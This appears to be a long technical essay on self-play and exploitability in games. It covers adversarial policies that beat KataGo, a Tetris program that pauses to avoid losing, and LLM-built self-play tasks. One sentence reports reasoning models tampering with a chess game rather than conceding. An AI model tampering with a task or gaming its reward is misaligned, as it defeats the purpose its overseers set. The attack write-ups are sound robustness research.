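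These tests are reasonable, but they cover a very particular sample. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, and a thousand search programs may miss most of the ways to play badly or well.

### A test on human chess games

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in games between people. They used games from Lichess (120,000 from each month) and the Free Internet Chess Server. They sorted players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and averaged the results between every pair of bands, counting a draw as 0.

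The largest clusters and the most three-way cycles appeared at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 in every year studied, with fewer above and below. In the same learning simulation that Czarnecki and colleagues used, populations of 50 or more bands converged, and no cluster was much larger than 50.

This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. A rating band mixes thousands of people with different styles, so a cycle between bands is not a cycle between strategies. When two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the result predicted from the players' ratings, and such predictions cannot form a cycle. Gaps are probably most common at the extremes, where there are few players, which would make the top and bottom look narrower. In the middle, neighbouring bands are almost equally strong, so random variation could easily create false cycles. The population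 result comes from the same table, so it has the same problems.

Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that cycles could explain why many players get stuck between ratings of 1300 and 1700, but most players are in that range anyway.

### What the narrow top means when the best players draw

A cycle requires some strategies to beat others, so if perfect play in chess leads to a draw, strategies that never lose cannot form one. Cycles should also be rare among strategies just below perfection. AlphaZero drew 97.9% of its slow games against itself. If two different programs drew that often, one could win every decisive game and still score only about 51%. No cycle among such programs would meet the 70% standard that Vinyals and colleagues used for StarCraft.

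This helps explain why plain self-play works so well in chess. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search and imitation of people start a program higher up the spinning top, where it can deal with cycles in a less elaborate way. AlphaZero had search, but AlphaStar did not and relied on imitation and a league.

The top is narrow only in that it has few cycles, and it may still contain a huge number of strategies. In tic-tac-toe, a player can open in the corner or the centre and never lose with either. Every strategy that never loses is an equilibrium strategy in this game, so a Nash clustering that includes all equilibrium strategies would put them all in the first cluster. A large cluster can therefore contain many ways to draw rather than many ways to counter an opponent.

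Training against a population does little to encourage agents to explore these alternatives. Consider again the version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, water, that draws against everything. If PSRO starts with water, it stops immediately because no move scores above 0 against water. If it starts with rock, it adds paper and scissors, then stops without trying water. Both populations have an exploitability of zero, but water never beats anyone, even an opponent who always plays scissors. Similarly, if the members of a chess population all draw with each other, the population needs some weaker players to show which of those members is best at winning.

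PSRO stops when it finds no response that gains anything. In rock-paper-scissors, this proves that the game can't be won, but in a large game reinforcement learning may have failed to find a winning response, as the programs trained on Nim often did.

### Digital Red Queen

In some recent work, language models write the members of a population as programs. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies that people can read. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method and reports in detail on whether the programs converge.

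Their programs play Core War, a game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. The memory has 8,000 cells, and a battle lasts up to 80,000 steps. At each step, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points, so two warriors that both last to the end score the same. The experiment works as follows:

1. Start with one warrior.
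2. Have a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write new warriors and modify existing ones.
3. Test each new warrior in battles against the champions of earlier rounds.
4. Sort the warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keep the best of each kind.
5. After many modifications, add the best warrior to the list of champions and begin the next round.

Step 4 is there to preserve variety within a round. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors in one category, the results got significantly worse.

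In the first experiment, a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors produced programs that together beat or tied 96.3% of those warriors. The average program beat or tied only 27.9%, because most had learned to beat one particular opponent.

They then ran many rounds from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions on 317 human-written warriors. The champions became more general over the rounds, and one of the best beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4.4%. When each new warrior faced the last ten champions instead of only the latest one, the number of three-way cycles fell by 77%.

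The programs converged in behaviour but not in code. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human warriors, and these scores became more alike across separate runs. They compared the code using a language model's numerical summaries of the text, and it stayed as varied as before. The convergence in behaviour was weak. It didn't appear in every run, and the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

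Some of this convergence may have come from the design. All the runs used the same language model and instructions. Warriors that beat most opponents also tend to have similar lists of scores, whatever their methods. Within a single run, each new champion is a smaller share of the opposition than the last, so the target changes less and less. Kumar and colleagues say they partly expected behaviour to settle for this reason, but found the convergence between separate runs more surprising.

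## Exploiting opponents and being exploited

The Core War programs that beat one opponent and lost to most others were good at exploitation but also highly exploitable. Exploitation means scoring more than the game value by taking advantage of a particular opponent's mistakes. Exploitability is a property of the strategy itself and doesn't depend on which opponent it faces.

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round, so this strategy has an exploitability of 1. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability earns an average of 0 against any opponent, so its exploitability is 0.

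There are also compromises. If the player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the average gain against this opponent is

0.25 × (p − s)

and the exploitability is the largest of p − r, r − s and s − p, which are what an opponent would gain by always playing scissors, paper or rock. The cheapest way to make a profit is to play paper more and scissors less, leaving rock alone for as long as possible:

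| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain per round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Dropping scissors entirely earns two-thirds of the available profit for a third of the maximum risk. The rest of the profit costs much more.

How much risk makes sense depends on the chance, q, that the opponent will switch to scissors. Always playing paper earns 0.25(1 − q) − q on average, which is positive only if q is below one in five. It beats the compromise in the third row only if q is below one in nine.

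The game's value of zero is only what a player can guarantee, so it doesn't determine which of these strategies is best. The choice is unusually stark in rock-paper-scissors because the safe strategy averages zero even against someone who always plays rock. A chess program that plays safely can still win when its opponent blunders, and a setting called contempt lets it take extra risks to win more often.

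### The argument that self-play is safe

Self-play doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe from exploitation. The argument for safety is that self-play converges to an equilibrium and that no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this argument and tests it on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero.

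In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game value against any opponent, so it needs adequate replies even to moves that no sensible player would make. Two copies of a program may never make those moves against each other, in which case their games won't reveal whether the replies are bad. Outside zero-sum games the guarantee disappears, because an opponent may be able to hurt a player by accepting a loss of its own.

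The claim about convergence is much weaker, because the proofs cover idealized learners, not neural networks like KataGo's. Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, because Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions. But any opponent that reliably beats KataGo gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

### How the attacks on KataGo worked

Wang and colleagues looked for such an opponent by training one, which they called the adversary:

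1. Freeze a copy of KataGo, so that it cannot learn during the attack.
2. Start the adversary from a random network, have it play against the frozen copy, and train it only on its own moves.
3. When the adversary searches ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its internal weights.

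Training the first successful adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, while some of the adversary's stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained those stones. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

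Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of search. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, this implies an exploitability of at least about 0.95 out of 1.

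The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. This cycle is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the spinning top hypothesis, which allows cycles only among players of similar skill. The looser version proposed by Czarnecki and colleagues is still consistent with the cycle because it compares whole groups of players, but it also gives less reason to trust any single strong program.

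KataGo failed the value test badly. It typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of these games, and often changed that estimate only one move before losing the ring. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, a search that can take over an hour on good consumer hardware.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

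### Defences that stopped only known attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with these rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two of its own. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

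The table includes the original attack and a 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues for comparison:

| Program under attack | Attack | KataGo-style search (visits per move) | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | "Gift" | 512 | 91 |
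| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on the newer attacks | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring | 4,096 | 4 |
| Transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78 |

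The "gift" attack needed only 6% as much computing as training its victim, KataGo. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The adversary can then revive a group of its stones that had looked dead. When KataGo searched more, the gift attack's win rate fell faster than the ring attacks' did.

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. Against the program from the nine-round experiment, the separately trained attack almost stopped working once the victim had 4,096 visits. Defending against known attacks also took less computing than finding them. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But an attacker who can keep training can respond to each defence, and Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack on every system they tested.

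KataGo retained what it learned in earlier rounds, unlike a learner that cycles. With at least a little search, each new version usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and each new adversary could usually beat all the earlier versions. Both sides improved, but KataGo still had weaknesses after every round.

### Why playing a copy misses the weakness

The transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional network was the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spots is unlikely to expose them. This is plausible but unproven, since they did not train a comparable Go program against a varied population of opponents. The cause could also be something about neural networks more generally.

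A KataGo developer gives a more specific explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the research. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network trains on few of them, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. Rings also have a huge number of variations, depending on the size of the ring, the safety of the group inside it and how many empty points each group has left. An adversary needs to find only one that works and then has little reason to look for others, so training KataGo on that one leaves many others that it hasn't trained on.

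According to the same developer, the gift attack works because the rule against repetition almost never changes which move is right. The network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule does, so the network has apparently learned to ignore the rule. Self-play can produce a superhuman Go program that misses this rule because it so rarely matters, unlike the small details that decide who wins at Nim, which always matter.

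KataGo has improved since these tests. It gained transformer networks in August 2026, and *Transformers are here*, from the KataGo-based Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. But better ordinary play is weak evidence of better resistance to attack. KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to attacks in 2022, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to a ring attack. The new networks may be safer, but testing that properly would require training a new adversary against them.

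### Scoring both sides of the trade-off

In games like Go, exploitation is hard to study separately from general skill. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much simpler test. An agent plays 1,000-round matches against each of 43 programs, most of them from a competition in the early 2000s. Some are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock, and others try to predict their opponents.

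The agent's population return is its average score per match. Its within-population exploitability is its average loss to whichever program does best against it. The overall score is the first number minus the second, so an agent has to win without leaving itself open:

| Agent | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, hand-written | 288 | 4 |
| Iocaine Powder, hand-written | 255 | 5 |
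| PopRL, trained on the 43 programs and another learner | 258 | 11 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201 | 46 |
| Best regret-minimizing agent | 165 | 16 |
| IMPALA, trained against another IMPALA agent | 16 | 9 |
| DeepNash's algorithm | −10 to −5 | 20 to 40 |
| Equal random choice | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Random choice has a true exploitability of zero. Its score of 9 comes from taking the worst of 43 noisy averages, so the small differences near the top of the table may also be noise.

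Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, such as by counting past moves or finding similar stretches of play. It then accounts for how far ahead the opponent might be thinking. If it predicts rock, for instance, the obvious reply is paper, but an opponent who expects paper will play scissors, which makes rock the right reply. Each prediction produces six such strategies, and the program uses whichever would have done best so far. Greenberg adds more ways of predicting.

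Two agents trained against each other with IMPALA, a policy-gradient method, became hard to exploit but earned only 16 points a match from the 43 programs. When Lanctot and colleagues used the same method to train an agent directly against those programs, it earned about 220. IMPALA agents could evidently learn to find the programs' weaknesses, but playing each other gave them little practice at it.

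Some of that profit depended on having trained against the same opponents. When IMPALA trained against 33 of the programs and then faced the other 10, it earned 120 to 130. PopRL adds a second learning agent to the set of opponents. It is meant to exploit opponents while being harder to exploit itself, much as exploiter agents protected the main agents in AlphaStar's league. It came close to the two best hand-written programs but did not beat either on the combined score.

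DeepNash's algorithm was hard to exploit, as intended, but made no profit. In this test it could remember only the previous round, so a version with a longer memory might do better. But memory also made one regret-minimizing agent easier to exploit. That agent earned 63 points without using the previous moves as context, 168 using the last round and 174 using the last two, while its exploitability rose from 22 to 48 and then to 100. Remembering the second round therefore added about 6 points of profit and 52 points of possible loss.

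These exploitability figures are lower limits, because the worst opponent among the 43 programs may be far from the worst possible. Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each of the original programs and found an average exploitability of 420, compared with 316 within the group. The underestimate is probably largest for the Chinchilla agent, which uses the language model to predict the opponent's most likely next move and always plays the move that beats it. An opponent with a copy of the model could work out every choice in advance and win all 1,000 rounds.

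### Language models that can exploit and language models that can hide

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with 411 people in 300-round games against 15 simple programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the programs with fixed habits, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. The open-weight GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

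To explain the difference, the study used an automated search to write short programs that predicted each player's moves. The best simple program for people tracked how often the opponent chose each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracked how the opponent's choice depended on the previous move. This fits the results, but a program that predicts a model's moves may not work the way the model does.

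None of the players could beat the most complicated of the fixed programs much more often than chance, and they generally did worse against programs that adapted to them. All 15 programs had patterns that a good enough opponent could exploit, so the players' limitations explain these results.

Language models can also be easy to exploit. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models against an adversary that knew the probability of each of their moves and played the best reply. Aligned models, which are trained further to be useful assistants, became more predictable in some rounds than the base models ever did. Training a model to give one good answer may make it worse at games where an opponent can exploit any move it favours.

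A prompt can make up for some of this. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model first writes a random string and then uses it to choose a move. Its average score was close to zero against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs that could see the full history of the match. Breaking even was a good result because the model could not see that history and so could not exploit its opponents.

### When playing for a win makes sense

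If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often and independently of the past, every strategy earns an average of 0 against it. A player who keeps looking for a pattern has failed to recognize that there is nothing to gain, and acting on an imagined pattern makes the player more predictable.

The same search can earn many points against a biased opponent. If the opponent plays rock half the time, it takes about 50 rounds on average for the evidence to favour this bias over equal play by 20 to 1. Always playing paper for the remaining 950 rounds of a 1,000-round match would then earn about 240 points, as long as the opponent doesn't adapt. A sensible player would watch for signs of a change and return to equal play if they appeared. The spending test of futility therefore has to specify the opponent, because whether taking risks to win is a mistake depends on who the opponent is,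 even though the game's value is always zero.

A lost position can be worth playing on against an opponent who may make mistakes. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start in each game, so KataGo won one game despite the handicap. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts Shin's chance of winning at the start of the last game at 99%. Shin won that game by avoiding fights and steadily building territory, and had five hours to think while KataGo was limited to 20 seconds a move.

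Yet KataGo had won the first game easily after surprising Shin with an early move, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). It also had an overwhelming record against other professionals with the same handicap, so the 99% estimate evidently applies more to near-perfect play than to games against people. A program that resigned whenever its estimated chance of winning fell to 1% would have given up all those wins before the first move.

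## Stalling, repetition and other degenerate play

Playing on in a bad position can pay, as it did for KataGo against Shin, but an agent can also play on just to keep the game from ending, for example by moving a piece back and forth or hiding in a corner until time runs out. People tend to call any such play degenerate if it looks bad. A stricter test is to ask whether it meets three conditions:

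1. It scores well under the rule as written.
2. It fails the purpose of the game.
3. It would disappear if the rule said what its authors meant.

Stalling is a hard case, because in a game of value zero it may be the best play. Suppose two players can each attack or wait. If both wait, they draw. If both attack, each wins half the time. A player who attacks while the other waits wins 40% of the time and loses 60%. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, one player's average payoffs are:

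| | Opponent attacks | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | −0.2 |
| Wait | +0.2 | 0 |

Waiting is better by 0.2 whatever the opponent does, so two perfect players wait until the game ends in a draw, which the rules allow and which scores 0. Calling this play degenerate would require evidence that the designers meant a draw to be worth less than 0.

### Shuffling pieces in Stratego

In Stratego, each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. An attack reveals the ranks of both pieces, so a player who attacks gives away information they could have kept by waiting.

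In 2022, DeepNash often moved a piece back and forth between two squares, threatening a weaker enemy piece each time. Perolat and colleagues found that this annoyed human opponents and sometimes led to a draw in a game DeepNash could have won. A win would have scored more, so those draws fail the first condition and were mistakes rather than degenerate play. One likely cause is that a late win was worth as much as an early one, which also explains why AlphaZero sometimes gave away its queen. Repeating a threat carried no penalty until 200 moves had passed without an attack, when the game ended in a draw.

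The team made two changes to discourage this. After three such threats, DeepNash could threaten the same piece in the same small area only once more before it had to try something else, unless it had no alternative. The team also altered the number that told the network how close the game was to an automatic draw. If r is the fraction of the 200 moves already used, the network instead received

r′ = 1 − (1 − r)²

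After 100 quiet moves, DeepNash received a value of 0.75 instead of 0.5, as if 150 moves had passed. Both changes applied only after training, so DeepNash never learned to stop repeating moves.

Stalling could also work against DeepNash, because its network gave small probabilities to obvious blunders and an opponent who kept making harmless moves would eventually see one. A blunder with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each move has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 moves. Perolat and colleagues dealt with this by removing moves with a probability below 3%.

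*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a much stronger Stratego program that still stalls. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Players noticed that it was more willing than people to accept a draw in the opening when advancing would lower its expected score. When it was behind, it stalled and harassed the opponent's pieces, which some players consider rude.

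This stalling is hard to call degenerate. A draw is a good result for a player who is behind, and the writers of the competitive rules had already considered repetition. A piece may not cross the same boundary between two squares on more than three turns in a row, and another rule limits longer chases. Ataraxos trained under both rules, so it stalled in a way that the rule writers had chosen to allow.

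Ataraxos draws far more often against itself than people do against each other, and its games against itself last longer. It drew less often against people, with no draws in 40 exhibition games at the 2025 world championship and 14 in 200 games against top players in Barrage, a version with eight pieces a side. This fits the attack-or-wait example, in which a draw requires both players to wait.

Sokota and colleagues also found that training worked better when games ended after 100 moves without an attack rather than 200, even though the program later played under the 200-move rule. They suggest that the shorter limit discouraged stalling and so produced games that were more useful for training.

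### Hiding from bombs in Pommerman

In Pommerman, a research version of the video game Bomberman, agents often become passive because they have not learned to attack safely. Players move around an 11 × 11 grid and place bombs that explode ten steps later. In the team version, two pairs fight each other, and the game is a tie if both pairs have a survivor after 800 steps. Bombs are the only weapon, but they can also kill the player who places them. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a worst case in which a player places a bomb in a narrow corridor and then moves at random. Only one of the 5⁹ (almost two million) possible paths is safe.

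Suppose a beginner who uses bombs wins with probability w, dies and loses with probability d, and otherwise ties. Its average reward for bombing is then w − d, whereas its reward for hiding from an equally harmless opponent is 0. Early in training, d is likely to be much larger than w, so the agent learns to hide. It then gets no practice at bombing. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) reports that agents often get stuck this way, and *Automated Gaming Pommerman* (2019) describes one that hid in a corner or between walls and placed no bombs. In *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018), agents learned to escape explosions first and were much slower to learn anything else.

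Hiding scores better than clumsy bombing, but a skilled bomber could beat an agent that hides. Hiding is therefore mainly a failure to learn, unlike waiting in the attack-or-wait example, which is the best play there. A rule that gives 0 for a tie makes this failure more likely.

Ties are common, but they don't always mean the agents are hiding. *Pommerman* (2018) reports that a standard hand-written player wins about 20% of four-player games against three copies of itself, which implies that roughly one game in five has no winner. In *Skynet* (2019), Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues trained a team against opponents that dodged explosions but never placed bombs. The team won less than 20% of its games, and almost all the rest were ties. Its opponents were hard to catch and could not attack, so the ties may show only that the team was bad at trapping them.

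It can also be easy to misjudge why an agent repeats itself. In *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues, 2019), the trained agents often alternated between two squares when no enemy was in sight. They had picked up the habit by imitating a hand-written player that did the same, so the reward was not the original cause.

### Pausing Tetris

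A Tetris program from 2013 is a much clearer case of degenerate play. Tom Murphy, a computer scientist, wrote software that used a recording of a person's game to find numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise, such as the score. It then looked ahead for button presses that would raise those numbers. At Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, and just before it would have lost, it paused the game and never resumed.

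Murphy's program paused Tetris because pausing looked best among the limited number of continuations it compared. Pausing kept its measure of success from falling but defeated the purpose of playing. The program would have stopped pausing if paused time had counted against it. The result resembles the ending of *WarGames*, but the program had not learned that Tetris was futile. Some reasoning models facing a much stronger chess engine have gone further and tampered with the game instead of conceding.

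### Tasks that teach nothing

Self-play can also produce degenerate training tasks. In some systems, a language model acts as a challenger that sets tasks and as a solver that attempts them. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had the challenger insert bugs into real software for the solver to repair. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the challenger's reward is:

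−1 if the bug fails a set of validity checks
−0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
1 − 1.8s otherwise

The reward is meant to encourage bugs that are hard but possible to fix. But Wei and colleagues argue that a capable challenger has dominant strategies, which score best whatever the solver does, and that the solver can learn nothing from them.

A simple guessing task shows how this could happen. Suppose the solver makes n independent attempts, each with a chance p of success. The challenger's average reward for a valid task is then

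1 − 1.8 × [p + (1 − p)ⁿ]

where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the reward is highest when p is about 26%, at roughly 0.37. A task that asks the solver to guess which of four numbers the challenger has secretly chosen gives p = 25%, and also earns about 0.37. An ordinary bug earns this much only while its difficulty happens to suit the solver, but the guessing task does so forever, because practice doesn't help.

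This would be harder to do in the software that Wei and colleagues used, because the solver can read the tests and run code. The challenger would have to write a test that checks the secret number without revealing it, and choose from so many numbers that the solver would rarely have time to find the right one. In their experiments, the challenger instead made superficial one-line changes when the instructions just asked for bugs, which gave the solver little to learn from. Telling the challenger to remove larger pieces of code or undo past improvements worked better. The full system gained 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two software-repair benchmarks, so the possibility of dominant strategies did not prevent useful learning here. A more capable challenger might be more likely to find such strategies.

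### What prevents collapse

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether better rewards or better filtering of tasks keeps this kind of training stable. Their challenger wrote short Python programs, and the solver predicted what each would print. The filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

The solver earned its reward either by matching the program's true output or by agreeing with itself across 16 answers. Under the agreement rule, each answer's reward was the fraction of the 16 that matched it. If all 16 were "7", each earned 1, even if the right answer was 12. The challenger earned more when the solver did badly, measured against either the true output or the output the challenger claimed.

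Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a very simple programming language in which every accepted program has exactly one output:

| Challenger's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Accuracy in Python (%) | Accuracy in the simple language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| True output | True output | On | 71 | 61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
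| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

Training was stable under every combination of rewards tested when the filter was on, but every Python run collapsed without it. When the reward came from agreement, the solver's answers converged on each other rather than on the correct answer. Once they all matched, they earned equal rewards, which gave the solver no signal to change. When the reward came from true outputs, the training data filled up with programs whose output was ambiguous or changed from run to run.

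Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without a filter, but this is true only of their Python experiments. In the simple language, a solver rewarded for true outputs stayed near its starting accuracy even without the filter. They explain that the language itself rules out ambiguous programs, as the filter would.

They also report that rewarding the challenger according to true outputs sped up the collapse in Python when the solver's reward came from agreement. They suggest that the solver's answers agree more easily on clean, well-structured tasks. In the simple language, however, the same combination ended with 38% accuracy, against 18% when the challenger's reward used its own claims instead.

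A slightly leaky filter harmed training before test accuracy fell. When the filter let through 5% of invalid Python programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its test accuracy stayed at about 67%. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20%, but fell to 0.4% at 40%.

Even a strict filter did not keep the challenger useful. Late in training, fewer than 1% of its proposals entered the pool of tasks, and the solver eventually stopped improving. The filter also would not rule out tasks that the solver can only guess at. For example, a program could scramble its input in a complicated way and print one of four numbers. It could run correctly and give the same output every time, but a solver that cannot run it would in practice have to guess.

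### Which reward changes remove stalling

The right remedy depends on why an agent stalls. If it hasn't learned to attack, a temporary reward for exploring can help. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, gave this reward a weight of

1 − tanh(1.2x)

where x is the average number of enemies that die per game and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The weight is 1 when no enemies die, about 0.17 when one does and 0.02 when both do, and the result of the game makes up the rest of the reward. Agents trained this way learned to place bombs and find opponents. When the weight instead fell on a fixed schedule, the agent got stuck in the second of three practice stages.

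If an agent stalls because a late win is worth as much as an early one, a small penalty for every move gives it a reason to finish. Discounting, which shrinks the final reward a little with every move, is a common alternative, but it penalizes a late loss less than an early one, so it encourages a losing player to stall. It also has no effect on draws, because their reward is already 0.

If waiting is the best play, as in the attack-or-wait example, the reward has to make a draw less attractive. A bonus for winning does this almost the same way as a penalty for drawing. For example, football leagues award 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Subtracting 1.5 from each and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, −1/3 and −1, which is ordinary scoring with a draw penalty of one third. This rescaling doesn't change which strategy is best once a game has started. It can matter if players are free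 to stay out, because under the league's scoring a draw is still better than getting no points for not playing.

Now suppose each player in the attack-or-wait example loses c for a draw. Two copies of one program use the same strategy, so the relevant equilibrium is the one in which both attack with the same probability:

| Draw penalty c | Chance that each attacks (%) | Draws (%) | Average payoff to each |
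|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 44 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 16 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 80 | 4 | −0.04 |

A draw penalty c below 0.2 lowers the score without changing how agents play, because attacking a player who waits still scores worse than a draw. Above 0.2, agents attack with probability 1 − 0.2/c, so draws become rarer as the penalty grows but never disappear. A penalty of k per move has the same effect if waiting makes the game last longer. If a drawn game lasts T moves longer than a decisive one, the per-move penalty works like a draw penalty of kT.

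Meisheri and colleagues used a severe penalty for ties in Pommerman, giving an agent −1 if both enemies survived, whether it tied or lost. Hiding until time ran out was then no better than dying in a failed attack. But the penalty also removed any reason to stay alive once the agent could no longer kill an enemy. The team changed several other parts of the training, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

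A draw penalty also means the game is no longer zero-sum, since a draw gives both players a negative payoff. Without a penalty, either player in the example can guarantee 0 by waiting. With a penalty of 0.5, the most a player can guarantee is −0.2, by always attacking, and the two copies lose an average of 0.08 each, so both would do better to leave the game with 0 if the rules allowed it.

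## Learning in games where both sides lose

The prisoner's dilemma produces the same kind of mutual loss without a draw penalty. In a version with points instead of prison sentences, each player either cooperates or defects, and the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, where each player gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Defecting guarantees a score of at least 1, and no strategy guarantees more, so an agent can get the highest score it can guarantee and still do badly.

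### Why independent learners defect

An independent learner improves its own payoff and treats the other player as part of its surroundings. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, describe both basic Q-learning, which estimates how much each action will earn, and gradient methods in this way. Suppose the learner cooperates with probability p and the other player with probability q. The learner's average payoff is

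J₁ = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq

and the effect of cooperating slightly more often is

∂J₁/∂p = −(1 + q)

This is negative for every q, so gradient learning always pushes p down. The push is strongest when the other player always cooperates.

The same change in p also affects the other player, whose payoff rises at the rate 4 − q. An independent learner's update leaves this out. If both players train on the sum of their payoffs, the two effects add up to

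−(1 + q) + (4 − q) = 3 − 2q

which is at least 1, so learning now pushes towards cooperation. The game and the algorithm are the same, and only the reward has changed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can correctly estimate that mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, and still have no reason to cooperate. It controls only its own action, so it cannot choose between those two outcomes. Defecting earns it more points whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects.

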